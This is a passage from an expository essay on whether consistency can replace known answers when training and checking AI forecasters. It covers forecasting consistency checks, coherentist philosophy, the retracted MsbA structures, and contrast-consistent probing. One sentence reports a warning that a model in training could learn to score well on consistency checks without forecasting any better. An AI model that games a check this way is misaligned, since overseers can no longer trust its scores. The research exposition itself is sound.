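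In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used questions that had already resolved, so they could compare consistency with accuracy. They took 242 questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and generated another 1,000 from news articles. A language model then wrote logically related questions for ten kinds of check. Each forecaster answered every question separately, and the researchers calculated how much a trader could be sure of winning by betting against the inconsistent forecasts.

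The table shows how strongly these violations correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The middle column, worked out from the relations themselves, shows whether a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes.

| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Does 50% pass? | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions |
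|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | same forecast for a reworded question | yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | P(A and B) within the limits given earlier | yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | P(A or B) at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), at most their sum or 1 | yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
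| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | no | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | no | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | the same for a chain of three events | no | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A if B) × P(B) + P(A if not B) × P(not B) | yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks. The three it fails include the two conditional checks, which had the highest correlations with the Brier score. But a forecaster that is certain of one possible world, right or wrong, passes all ten, so the correlations must depend on the kinds of forecaster that people actually build. Paleka and colleagues attribute part of the correlation to better models being both more consistent and more accurate. They found that the models' error rates on a general test of college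 knowledge had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score on the two sets of questions, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for consistency.

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer match among fifteen more recent models. They gave each model a stock's returns over the past 60 days and asked for the probabilities of 14 events on the next trading day. The events came from dividing the possible returns into four ranges and combining these in every way. The models' rankings on coherence and on accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. The differences in coherence were far larger, however. The guaranteed profit per dollar staked varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. (Some of the models had training data from after the test period, which may have affected their accuracy.)

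The narrow range of Brier scores is not surprising, because next-day stock returns are very hard to predict. If the returns followed a bell curve, someone who forecast the bell curve's probabilities for every stock on every day would be perfectly coherent and could expect a score of about 0.205. That score is in the middle of the range and requires no knowledge of any particular stock. More coherence would not have helped the best model much either. The guaranteed profit equals the largest gap between the model's forecasts and the coherent set that makes this gap as small as possible. With a gap of 0.002, the guaranteed improvement in the Brier score is at most 0.002², or 0.000004.

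Research on human judgment shows that coherence can help identify people who know more. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski and colleagues (2013) asked people for extra, logically related probabilities. They adjusted each person's answers to make them coherent, then gave more weight to the people whose answers needed less adjustment. This improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

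Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed data from that work, in which 58 students judged statements on 60 topics of general knowledge. One set of statements was that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Incoherence here is the distance ι between a person's answers and the nearest coherent ones. One of the weighting formulas they compared is

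weight = e^(−βι)

where a larger β favours coherent people more strongly. A student who is certain that it was Aldrin answers 0 for Armstrong, 1 for Aldrin and 1 for either. These answers are coherent, so the student gets full weight. The method works only if such confident mistakes are rarer than the muddled answers of people who are guessing.

Collins and colleagues describe two reasons coherent judgments may also be accurate. Coherence can produce accuracy in tasks where the right answer comes from applying the rules of probability to given statistics. It can also be a sign of knowledge, since people who know the answer to a general-knowledge question tend to give probabilities that fit together. They found that weighting people's judgments by their coherence works less well when the question format makes coherence trivial to achieve, and that a person's coherence on one task was of limited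 use for predicting accuracy on another.

Coherence can be just as easy for a language model. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single query, its incoherence fell almost to zero. Training on constraints also makes coherence easy, so it may make coherence a weaker sign of accuracy.

### Does making a forecaster coherent make it better?

Fluri and colleagues tried prompting as a rough substitute for training, telling GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and then answer both. The rate of strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on the negation check, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on reworded questions and from 58.8% to 68.6% on Bayes' rule. The researchers did not consider the Bayes' rule change significant. The accuracy of GPT-4's forecasts was still unknown.

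Paleka and colleagues also measured accuracy. They built a program that takes a forecast from GPT-4o-mini, asks the same model related questions, and replaces the forecast with the one that a trader exploiting the inconsistencies would choose. The program can repeat this process, and the table gives the results on news questions after four rounds.

| Constraint enforced | Average violation of that constraint | Average violation over all ten | Brier score |
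|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 0.036 → 0.003 and 0.013 → 0.001 | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each constraint had the intended effect on its own check. But enforcing negation made the forecasts less accurate and more than doubled the violations of the conditional check, from 0.062 to 0.131. This is consistent with the theorem of Predd and colleagues, because the program adjusts the forecasts for a question and its negation together, while the Brier score here covers only the original question. If the model is worse at answering negated questions, the adjustment brings some of that error into the original forecast.

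Enforcing paraphrase consistency helped a little, but it amounts to averaging the model's answers to several wordings of one question. Averaging often improves forecasts, so the gain may have little to do with consistency. Paleka and colleagues conclude that their method did not reliably improve accuracy. They warn that a model in training could learn to score well on consistency without forecasting any better, and suggest using a second model to look for checks that the first would fail.

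The most recent experiment combines consistency with known outcomes. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, started from a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. For each question, another model wrote a group of related ones: the opposite, a full set of alternatives, and a chain of more and less demanding versions. The GPT-5.1 system answered them all, giving its reasons. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the whole group and revise the probabilities. Its loss had three terms with roughly equal weight:

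loss = Brier score + consistency penalty + squared distance from the first forecasts

On 1,587 later questions, the revised forecasts had a 9.3% better Brier score, and the measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. The first term of the loss uses actual outcomes, which are anchors, so this was not constraint-only supervision. The comparisons with other methods help to separate the effects:

- Moving the first forecasts to the nearest consistent ones removed all the violations and improved the Brier score by 2.8%.
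- Asking a language model to reconcile the forecasts, without training it, also removed all the violations but made the Brier score 4.0% worse.
- Averaging ten runs of the original forecaster improved the Brier score by 6.6%, although it removed only about half of the inconsistency.
- Training the smaller model without showing it the forecaster's reasons reduced its gain from 9.3% to 2.7%.

The first two methods were both perfectly consistent, but one improved the forecasts and the other made them worse. The last comparison suggests that much of the benefit came from the evidence in the reasons. When two forecasts conflict, the reasons may show which one is based on better information.

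Most other recent work trains forecasters on outcomes alone. *FutureWorld* (2026) and *AlphaBet* (2026) use the negative Brier score as the reward once a question has resolved, and *Future-as-Label* (2026) uses a logarithmic score. In *FutureWorld*, forecasts generally became more accurate over eight days of training on new events. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), earlier projects of this kind improved the Brier score by 5% to 10%. The same paper warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, which probably means the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

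Training on outcomes can also improve consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for correct answers and good Brier scores. Andrews reports that its violations on Paleka and colleagues' consistency checks decreased, although the training did not target them. This effect would help to explain why accuracy and consistency go together across models, but it doesn't follow that making a forecaster more consistent would also make it more accurate.

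There is less evidence about training on consistency without outcomes. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions, not forecasts. They had a model answer the same question repeatedly while it could see its earlier answers. Its own answers add no new information, so its probabilities should not drift in a predictable direction, but at first they did. Fine-tuning on a loss that penalised the drift greatly reduced it "without sacrificing accuracy". This is reassuring, but a weaker result than an improvement in accuracy.

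None of these experiments trained a forecaster from constraints alone and then scored it on real events. The case for training on constraints alone is strongest for distant events, whose outcomes are not yet known. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B about stock returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead, and found guaranteed profits of 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008 per dollar staked, respectively. A developer could start training a model today to reduce these profits, but would have to wait up to ten years to learn whether the forecasts had become more accurate.

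## Can a whole theory be consistent and false?

Philosophers have argued for more than a century about whether beliefs that fit together are likely to be true. They usually mean all of a person's beliefs rather than a list of forecasts, and their idea of coherence requires more than obeying the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the criteria that Laurence BonJour proposed in 1985. Besides consistency, they include many inferential connections between the beliefs, few isolated groups of beliefs and few unexplained anomalies. A theory can meet these stricter criteria and still be false.

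### Bishop Stubbs

The same encyclopedia's entry on *The Coherence Theory of Truth* defines the theory as the view that a proposition is true exactly when it fits together with a particular set of propositions. Bertrand Russell attacked this view in a 1907 article about the philosopher Harold Joachim, though Candlish and Damnjanovic argue that Joachim never held it and that its name seems to have come from Russell. Russell's example was William Stubbs, a bishop and historian who had died of natural causes. The claim that Stubbs was hanged for murder contradicts what we know about him, but it fits into another story with a victim, a trial and newspaper reports of the execution. If truth were only coherence, that story would be as true as the real one.

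A defender of the coherence theory can reply that the claim that Bishop Stubbs was hanged does not cohere with the known facts. Russell answered that this reply needs some other notion of truth to pick out one set of propositions as known. The Philosophers' Magazine describes the "Bishop Stubbs objection" as the standard objection to the theory.

Most modern coherentists accept that truth depends on the world, and claim only that coherence justifies beliefs. They face the objection in two forms. The isolation objection is that coherence is internal to a system of beliefs, so it is unclear why it should be a guide to anything outside that system. The alternative-systems objection is that any coherent system has rivals that are just as coherent but incompatible with it, and if coherence were enough, all of them would be justified. The seven false readings of the four-symbol puzzle are small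 examples of such alternative systems.

BonJour's reply relied on observation. Some beliefs, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk, simply come to us, and BonJour called these "cognitively spontaneous". A system of beliefs about the world must treat a good variety of them as reliable. Since new ones keep arriving, a false system should eventually conflict with some of them, and a system that stays coherent for a long time is probably close to the truth.

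This reply makes the story of the hanged bishop much harder to defend, but it no longer relies on coherence alone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* points out that even in 1985 BonJour did not regard coherence as sufficient for justification. Philosophers often classify such views as weak foundationalism, which holds that coherence can strengthen beliefs that already have some support but cannot justify beliefs from scratch. BonJour later retreated from coherentism. Spontaneous beliefs partly serve as anchors, although nobody has to know that any particular one is correct. In constraint-only supervision, the score includes neither spontaneous beliefs nor anchors.

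### Newman's objection

A related problem concerns what a theory is about. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that we can know the structure of the unperceived world but nothing else about it. Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that knowing only its structure would amount to knowing almost nothing about it.

Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. One of Newman's examples is a society of four people. A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, and D knows A, but A and C don't know each other, and neither do B and D. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each pair who know each other, we get a ring.

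Suppose someone knows only that the four people form a ring. There are 24 ways to place four names around it. Eight of them match the real acquaintances, because rotating or reflecting the ring doesn't change who is next to whom. The other 16 are wrong. For instance, the order A, B, D, C puts A next to C, who have never met each other.

Newman's objection goes further. If we claim only that *some* relation arranges the four people in a ring, we would be right even if none of them had ever met, because we could list the pairs AB, BC, CD and DA and count being on the list as a relation. In general, any collection of things can have any structure that is possible for that number of things. We can therefore learn only how many things the world contains from a purely structural theory.

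Newman argued that it is not enough for a defender to count only real relations and exclude arbitrary lists. He gave the example of four objects named a, α, β and γ, and a structure that joins the first to each of the others. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" has exactly this structure, and it is not just a list. The defender then has to exclude trivial relations and keep important ones, but we cannot compare the importance of relations if we know only which things they join. Newman concluded that we must know at least one relation directly, such as the closeness of two events in space and time.

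Russell conceded the point in a letter of April 1928, at least as the letter appears in his autobiography. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from that text. *Is structure not enough?* (2003) defends Russell's position, arguing that Newman did not establish that structural claims are uninformative. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of a structural theory. If the theory claims only that some relations of the right form exist, it reduces to a claim about how many objects there are. If it describes the structure of particular relations, it has real content but does not identify the objects. On the second reading, we know that acquaintance forms a ring, but not which person is in which position.

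For a trained model, much depends on whether its outputs already have a meaning. A forecast about battery prices does, because the question is in English. The networks that had to recognise Mario and Peach were closer to the situation Newman describes, because little besides the constraints and the networks' design connected the output called "Peach" to the character Peach.

### When agreement is evidence

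The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement can be strong evidence even when it comes from unreliable witnesses. So many false stories are possible that two witnesses who are both wrong, and have not spoken to each other, will rarely tell the same one. If their stories match, the most likely explanation is that both are true. Lewis added that each report needs at least a little credibility of its own, but BonJour thought independence was enough.

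A small calculation can test this. Exactly one of ten suspects is guilty, and at first each is equally likely to be. A witness names the right person with probability r, and otherwise names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. Both witnesses name John. If John is guilty, this had a probability of r². If one of the other nine is guilty, each witness had a probability of (1 − r)/9 of naming John. So

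P(John is guilty) = r² / (r² + 9 × ((1 − r)/9)²)

The last three rows of the table allow for copying, which this formula leaves out.

| Each witness is right | Second witness | Probability that John is guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | independent | 0.10 |
| 30% of the time | independent | 0.62 |
| 30% of the time | copies the first one time in ten | 0.48 |
| 30% of the time | copies the first half the time | 0.34 |
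| 30% of the time | always copies the first | 0.30 |

When witnesses choose among ten names, one who is right 10% of the time does no better than chance. If two such witnesses, or even a hundred, give the same name, it is no more likely to be right. If each is right 30% of the time, a second independent witness who gives the same name roughly doubles the probability that it is right, and a third raises it to 0.86. Even a little copying among the witnesses removes much of this gain.

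Lewis was therefore right about credibility, given the usual definition of independence. Michael Huemer gave a first argument for this in 1997, and Erik Olsson a more general proof in 2002. Let A be the claim, and let E₁ and E₂ be the reports that it is true. The proof has two premises:

- *Conditional independence.* Once we know whether A is true, one report tells us nothing more about whether the other will occur.
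- *No individual credibility.* P(A | E₁) = P(A | E₂) = P(A).

By Bayes' theorem, the second premise means that each report is equally probable whether A is true or false. The first premise allows us to multiply:

P(E₁ and E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | not A) × P(E₂ | not A) = P(E₁ and E₂ | not A)

The agreement is also equally probable either way, so it leaves the probability of A unchanged.

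Huemer later rejected both premises. In place of the second, he proposed that a report leaves the probability of A unchanged if the other witness does *not* back it up. He also defined independence differently, and showed that agreement can raise the probability of A under the new conditions. Olsson notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that these conditions do not guarantee this result.

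Lewis's argument also requires mistaken witnesses to spread their accusations. Suppose that John was standing nearest the scene, so that if he is innocent, every mistaken witness names him. Two witnesses who are each right 30% of the time, and who have never met, both accuse John. The probability that he is guilty is then

0.3² / (0.3² + 9 × 0.7²) = 0.02

This is a fifth of what it was before anyone spoke. An investigator who had not noticed where John was standing would still get 0.62. Two AI models that learned from the same mistaken texts could agree for a similar reason.

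Training on constraints removes the independence that Lewis relied on. Two answers from one model already share a source, and the training rewards the second for being consistent with the first even if the first is wrong.

### Does more coherence mean more truth?

Suppose now that the sources are independent and each has some credibility. It would be natural to expect that, other things being equal, the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that this expectation, which they call Separability, conflicts with three other plausible assumptions:

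- *Holism.* Sets of any size can be more or less coherent.
- *Ordering.* Of any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other, and these comparisons are transitive.
- *Probabilism.* The coherence of a set depends only on the probabilities of the propositions in it and of their combinations.

For the proof, let x be the probability of a report if its content is false, divided by its probability if the content is true. The reliability of the source is 1 − x. On this scale, the witness who is right 10% of the time has a reliability of 0, and the one who is right 30% of the time has 0.74. Let aᵢ be the probability, before anyone reports, that exactly i of the n claims are false. After n reports, the probability that all the claims are true is

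a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three claims:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| No claim false (a₀) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Exactly one false (a₁) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Exactly two false (a₂) | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| All three false (a₃) | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Probability that all are true after reports of reliability 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Probability that all are true after reports of reliability 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

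When the sources are very reliable, two false reports are so improbable that the main risk is a single one, and the second set is less likely to contain exactly one false claim. Two errors become a serious possibility when the sources are less reliable, and the second set is far more likely to contain two false claims. Probabilism implies that coherence does not depend on the reliability of the sources, so whichever set is more coherent, there is a level of reliability at which it is less likely to be true than the other. Bovens and Hartmann regard Ordering as the weakest of the four assumptions, since some pairs of sets may have no answer as to which is more coherent.

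Olsson proved a similar theorem in 2005 using only two witnesses who make the same claim. He fixed the initial chance that a witness is reliable and varied the prior probability of the claim. In the suspects example, suppose each witness recognises the culprit two times in nine and otherwise names a suspect at random. With ten suspects, each witness is then right 30% of the time. If both name John, the probability that he is guilty is 0.71 with two suspects, 0.60 with five and 0.90 with a hundred. Adding suspects makes John less likely to be the culprit to begin with, but it also makes two witnesses less likely to agree by chance.

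Tomoji Shogenji's well-known measure of coherence divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. For two witnesses who both name John, this equals the number of suspects, so it is higher with 5 suspects than with 2, even though John is less likely to be guilty. A measure that ranked cases in the opposite order would be wrong about 5 and 100 suspects. Olsson proved that every measure of coherence fails in some such comparison, unless it gives all cases of this kind the same value.

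Some philosophers respond by holding more factors equal in the comparison. The encyclopedia warns that if this goes too far, the claim that coherence is linked to truth becomes true by definition. Others accept the theorems and look for a weaker link. In computer simulations, Staffan Angere found that higher coherence usually went with higher probability for almost all the established measures. The theorems allow this because they rule out only a link without exceptions. His result also resembles the evidence on forecasting, where more consistent forecasters were usually, but not always, more accurate.

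### The protein structures from Geoffrey Chang's laboratory

Scientific theories have to satisfy many constraints at once, and researchers measure how well they do so. Between 2001 and 2005, Geoffrey Chang's laboratory at the Scripps Research Institute published five papers on the structures of MsbA and EmrE, two proteins that carry substances across the membranes of bacteria. All the structures were wrong, although nobody had fabricated any data. Chang and his colleagues retracted three papers in December 2006, and the other two were retracted in 2007. By then other papers had cited the five 729 times, according to Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio*.

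The laboratory used X-ray crystallography. X-rays pass through a crystal of the protein and produce a pattern of spots, whose brightness a detector records. To turn the pattern into a picture, the researchers also need each spot's phase, which the detector cannot record. They can recover the phases by soaking heavy atoms, such as mercury, into the crystal. These atoms cause small differences in brightness between paired spots, which show where the heavy atoms are, and those positions give the phases. Software then uses the brightnesses and phases to calculate a map of where the electrons are densest, and the researchers build a model of the protein into the map.

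The differences in brightness leave one ambiguity. If heavy atoms at positions (x, y, z) fit them, so do heavy atoms at (−x, −y, −z). Normally only the correct arrangement leads to a readable map, so researchers can tell which is right. But a program in Chang's laboratory had swapped the two spots in each pair, which reversed the sign of every difference. As Jeffrey (2009) explains in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, the inverted arrangement then gives the readable map, which is a mirror image of the true one. Either the reversed signs or the inverted arrangement alone would have ruined the map, but together they form a symmetry that leaves it readable.

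Jeffrey tested how well the usual quality measures could detect this. He took good data for two other proteins, reversed the sign of the differences, and ran standard software on both versions. A correlation that crystallographers watch at this stage was 73.5% with the original data and 73.6% with the reversed data for the first protein, and 64.8% and 64.3% for the second. The reversed data also agreed with the phases that the software had calculated from them, so at this stage the false solution was as consistent as the true one.

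The next stage should have exposed the error, because crystallographers know the handedness of proteins independently. The amino acids in natural proteins are nearly all of one hand and do not fit a mirror-image map. The mismatch is easy to see in a sharp map, but the first MsbA structure had a resolution of only 4.5 ångströms, at which the direction of a protein's spirals is very hard to make out. Chang's team fitted a model of normal handedness into the inverted map and joined some of its parts in the wrong order. Essentially every atom in the model was in the wrong position. Jeffrey shows that inverting the model does not give the right structure, since the spirals are in roughly the right places but the chains do not match, so the news reports that described it as a mirror image were wrong.

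One quality measure did indicate a problem. The R factor measures the mismatch between the data and the model's predictions, and the free R factor does the same for data held back from the fitting. The first MsbA model had a free R factor of 45%. Published structures of similar resolution averaged 33%, and the worst was 45%. The team attributed the mismatch to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the model at once, which lowered the free R factor to 38%. But the gap between the free and ordinary R factors grew from 7 to 11 percentage points, a sign of overfitting.

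Two other choices made the figures look better. The team picked the held-back data at random, but because the crystals contained several copies of each protein, these data were not fully independent of the rest. The team also discarded the weakest measurements for some of the structures.

| Structure | Free R factor, wrong structure | Free R factor, corrected structure |
|---|---|---|
| MsbA from *E. coli* | 38% | 31% |
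| MsbA from *S. typhimurium* | 33% | 36% |
| EmrE with a bound molecule | 35% | 36% |
| EmrE alone | 35% | 36% |

In three of the four cases, the wrong structure had the better score. The comparison is not quite fair, because the corrected structures used different methods and sometimes had a different resolution, but someone choosing by this score would usually have chosen wrongly. A comparison with a known protein was also inconclusive. One section of MsbA resembles part of another protein whose structure was already available, and for *S. typhimurium* the wrong model matched that part more closely than the corrected model did.

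The later papers agreed with the earlier ones in part because the same faulty program had processed the data. Jeffrey also concludes that the earlier structures influenced how the team read the later maps. The later papers were therefore not fully independent confirmation, even though each had its own crystals and its own phases.

Biochemists had evidence against the first structure from the start. Christopher Higgins of Imperial College London told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". *A Scientist's Nightmare* (Miller, 2006, in *Science*) reported that David Clarke's team in Toronto had trouble persuading journals to accept results that contradicted the structure. Clarke also said that grant panels he served on were hard on applicants with conflicting results.

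In September 2006, Kaspar Locher's group in Zurich published the structure of Sav1866, a protein related to MsbA. It looked very different from Chang's MsbA structures. When Locher put it on a screen beside one of them, he realised within minutes that Chang's was inverted. Chang read the paper and quickly traced the error to his program. Locher could spot the error without any new measurement of MsbA because he had a correct structure of a similar protein.

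## Does consistency single out what a model knows to be true?

Locher had a correct structure to compare with the false one. Supervisors without one may still be able to use the model itself, because a language model trained on much of what people have written probably represents many facts that it does not reliably state. If consistency could distinguish these facts from everything else the model represents, nobody would need to supply the answers. Researchers first tried to use consistency this way by searching inside models, and later by having models label their own training data.

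### A probe for truth

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that the truth is useful for predicting text, so a model may represent it internally even when its output is false. The paper's method, contrast-consistent search, looks for this representation in the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while processing a text.

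The method takes a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and writes it out once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with the answer "No" (x⁻). One of these texts is true and the other is false. The model processes both, and the researchers record its activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). The most obvious difference between the two is only that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a probability that the text is true:

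p(x) = σ(θ·φ(x) + b)

Here θ and b are the adjustable numbers, and σ squeezes any value into the range from 0 to 1. The language model itself does not change. For each question, the probe's loss is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one probability is close to zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

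The loss does not determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", because reversing all of a perfectly consistent probe's answers leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues used whichever interpretation gave the higher accuracy. On ten sets of questions, averaged over five models, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels.

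The most suggestive result came from misleading prompts. When wrongly answered questions preceded the real one, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe therefore seemed to find something closer to knowledge than the model's own answers. But these prompts did not mislead most of the other models, so the same test was not possible with them.

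### Any yes-or-no feature will do

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy their loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies it.

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for example 1 if the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then

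[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

The second is min{h, 1 − h}², which is also zero because either h or 1 − h is 0. No probe can have a loss below zero, so this one is optimal, and its answer to every question is h.

The theorem holds because the constraint connects only the two halves of each pair, not one question to another, so each question can have either answer. With n questions, 2ⁿ sets of answers satisfy the constraint (1,024 for ten questions), and only one of them is entirely true.

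A second theorem covers probes with an imperfect loss. Take any probe, choose any of the questions, and replace both probabilities for each chosen question with one minus their value. The loss stays the same, so every question has its own symmetry. (This requires a small correction to the loss, which otherwise slightly favours low probabilities.)

Farquhar and colleagues point out that the theorems prove only that such probes exist. Training might not find them, and a probe this simple can't compute every rule. To work on new questions, the probe needs a feature that the model already represents in a simple form. The number of letters is probably not such a feature, but the probe could find many others instead of truth.

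They tested some of these competitors by altering the prompts. One task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. The probes classified the reviews well before these words were added, but afterward their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many probes instead identified the inserted word perfectly. A probe trained on correct labels still classified the reviews well, so the activations still contained the information about the review.

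Because real data rarely contain anything so artificial, another version of the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice. It described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A model trained to follow instructions showed the same clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs, since checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice would give the same result.

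That explanation doesn't fit their next experiment, in which Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified. The task was to choose the text's topic. In the examples in the prompt, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would have, and did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

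The consistency term seems to have contributed little even where contrast-consistent search worked. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the differences between the paired activations vary most, gave much the same answers without using that term. This suggests that contrast-consistent search works only when truth is the most prominent difference within the pairs.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding constraints that connect different questions would be enough to single out what a model knows. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and these beliefs can also be consistent. An astrologer's opinions, for example, can be as logically consistent as an astronomer's. Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to contain many such belief systems, whereas Burns had suggested there would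 be few enough for researchers to list them and identify the model's own.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen and colleagues chose a different way of using a model's knowledge. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, starts with a list of unlabelled claims x₁, x₂ and so on, and searches for the true-or-false labels y₁, y₂ and so on with the highest score:

U = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions)

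The sum is called mutual predictability. To calculate it, the researchers take each claim in turn, put the other claims and their labels into the model's prompt as examples, and measure the probability the model assigns to the label yᵢ. The number α sets the weight of this sum relative to the contradictions.

One of their examples has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. There are 16 ways to label these claims true or false. Logic requires each claim and its opposite to have different labels, which leaves four ways. Mutual predictability favours two of them: either honesty and correct code are both labelled more harmless, or lying and cheating are. The model's understanding of the word "harmless"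 then decides between these two.

Trying every labelling is impossible for thousands of claims, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of relabelling the two claims involved and keep the best.
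4. Accept the change if it raises the score U. If it changes the score by a negative amount Δ, accept it with probability e^(Δ/T).
5. Lower T gradually and return to step 2.

A high T at the start lets the search leave a poor labelling even if the score first gets worse. Researchers then give the model the finished labels as examples or fine-tune it on them.

The table shows the resulting accuracy on four tasks. For the probes, Wen and colleagues used hindsight to choose the best layer of the network and the better of the two directions.

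| Task | Contrast-consistent probe | Labels from internal coherence maximisation | Labels from GPT-4o | Benchmark or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |
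| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | | 79.7% | 77.0% | 80.5% |

Models are much better than people at the last task. Five human annotators averaged about 60%, and prompting the model with their labels did not bring out its full ability. Wen and colleagues also used a version of the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its average score matched that of an assistant trained on Anthropic's human labels, with better results on chat and safety and worse results on mathematics and code.

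These results are much better than those of the probes, but the constraints account for only part of the improvement. Without the penalty for contradictions, results on the misconceptions were only slightly worse. On the task of comparing responses for helpfulness, however, the search without the penalty almost always reached the trivial solution of giving every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that their success comes mainly from mutual predictability, although it may also enforce subtler kinds of consistency. The explicit constraints exclude some useless labellings, and the model's prior determines which of the rest the search selects.

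This also explains the failure on poems about the sun. The intended labelling is highly coherent, because anyone who has noticed the rule can predict each label from the others. But the model's prior doesn't connect good poems with the sun.

Labels from this method also gave better results than equally accurate labels with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that the method's labels agree better with the model's understanding of the task. If so, the remaining errors probably also come from that understanding, which would make them shared errors.

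### Simpler methods and a leak

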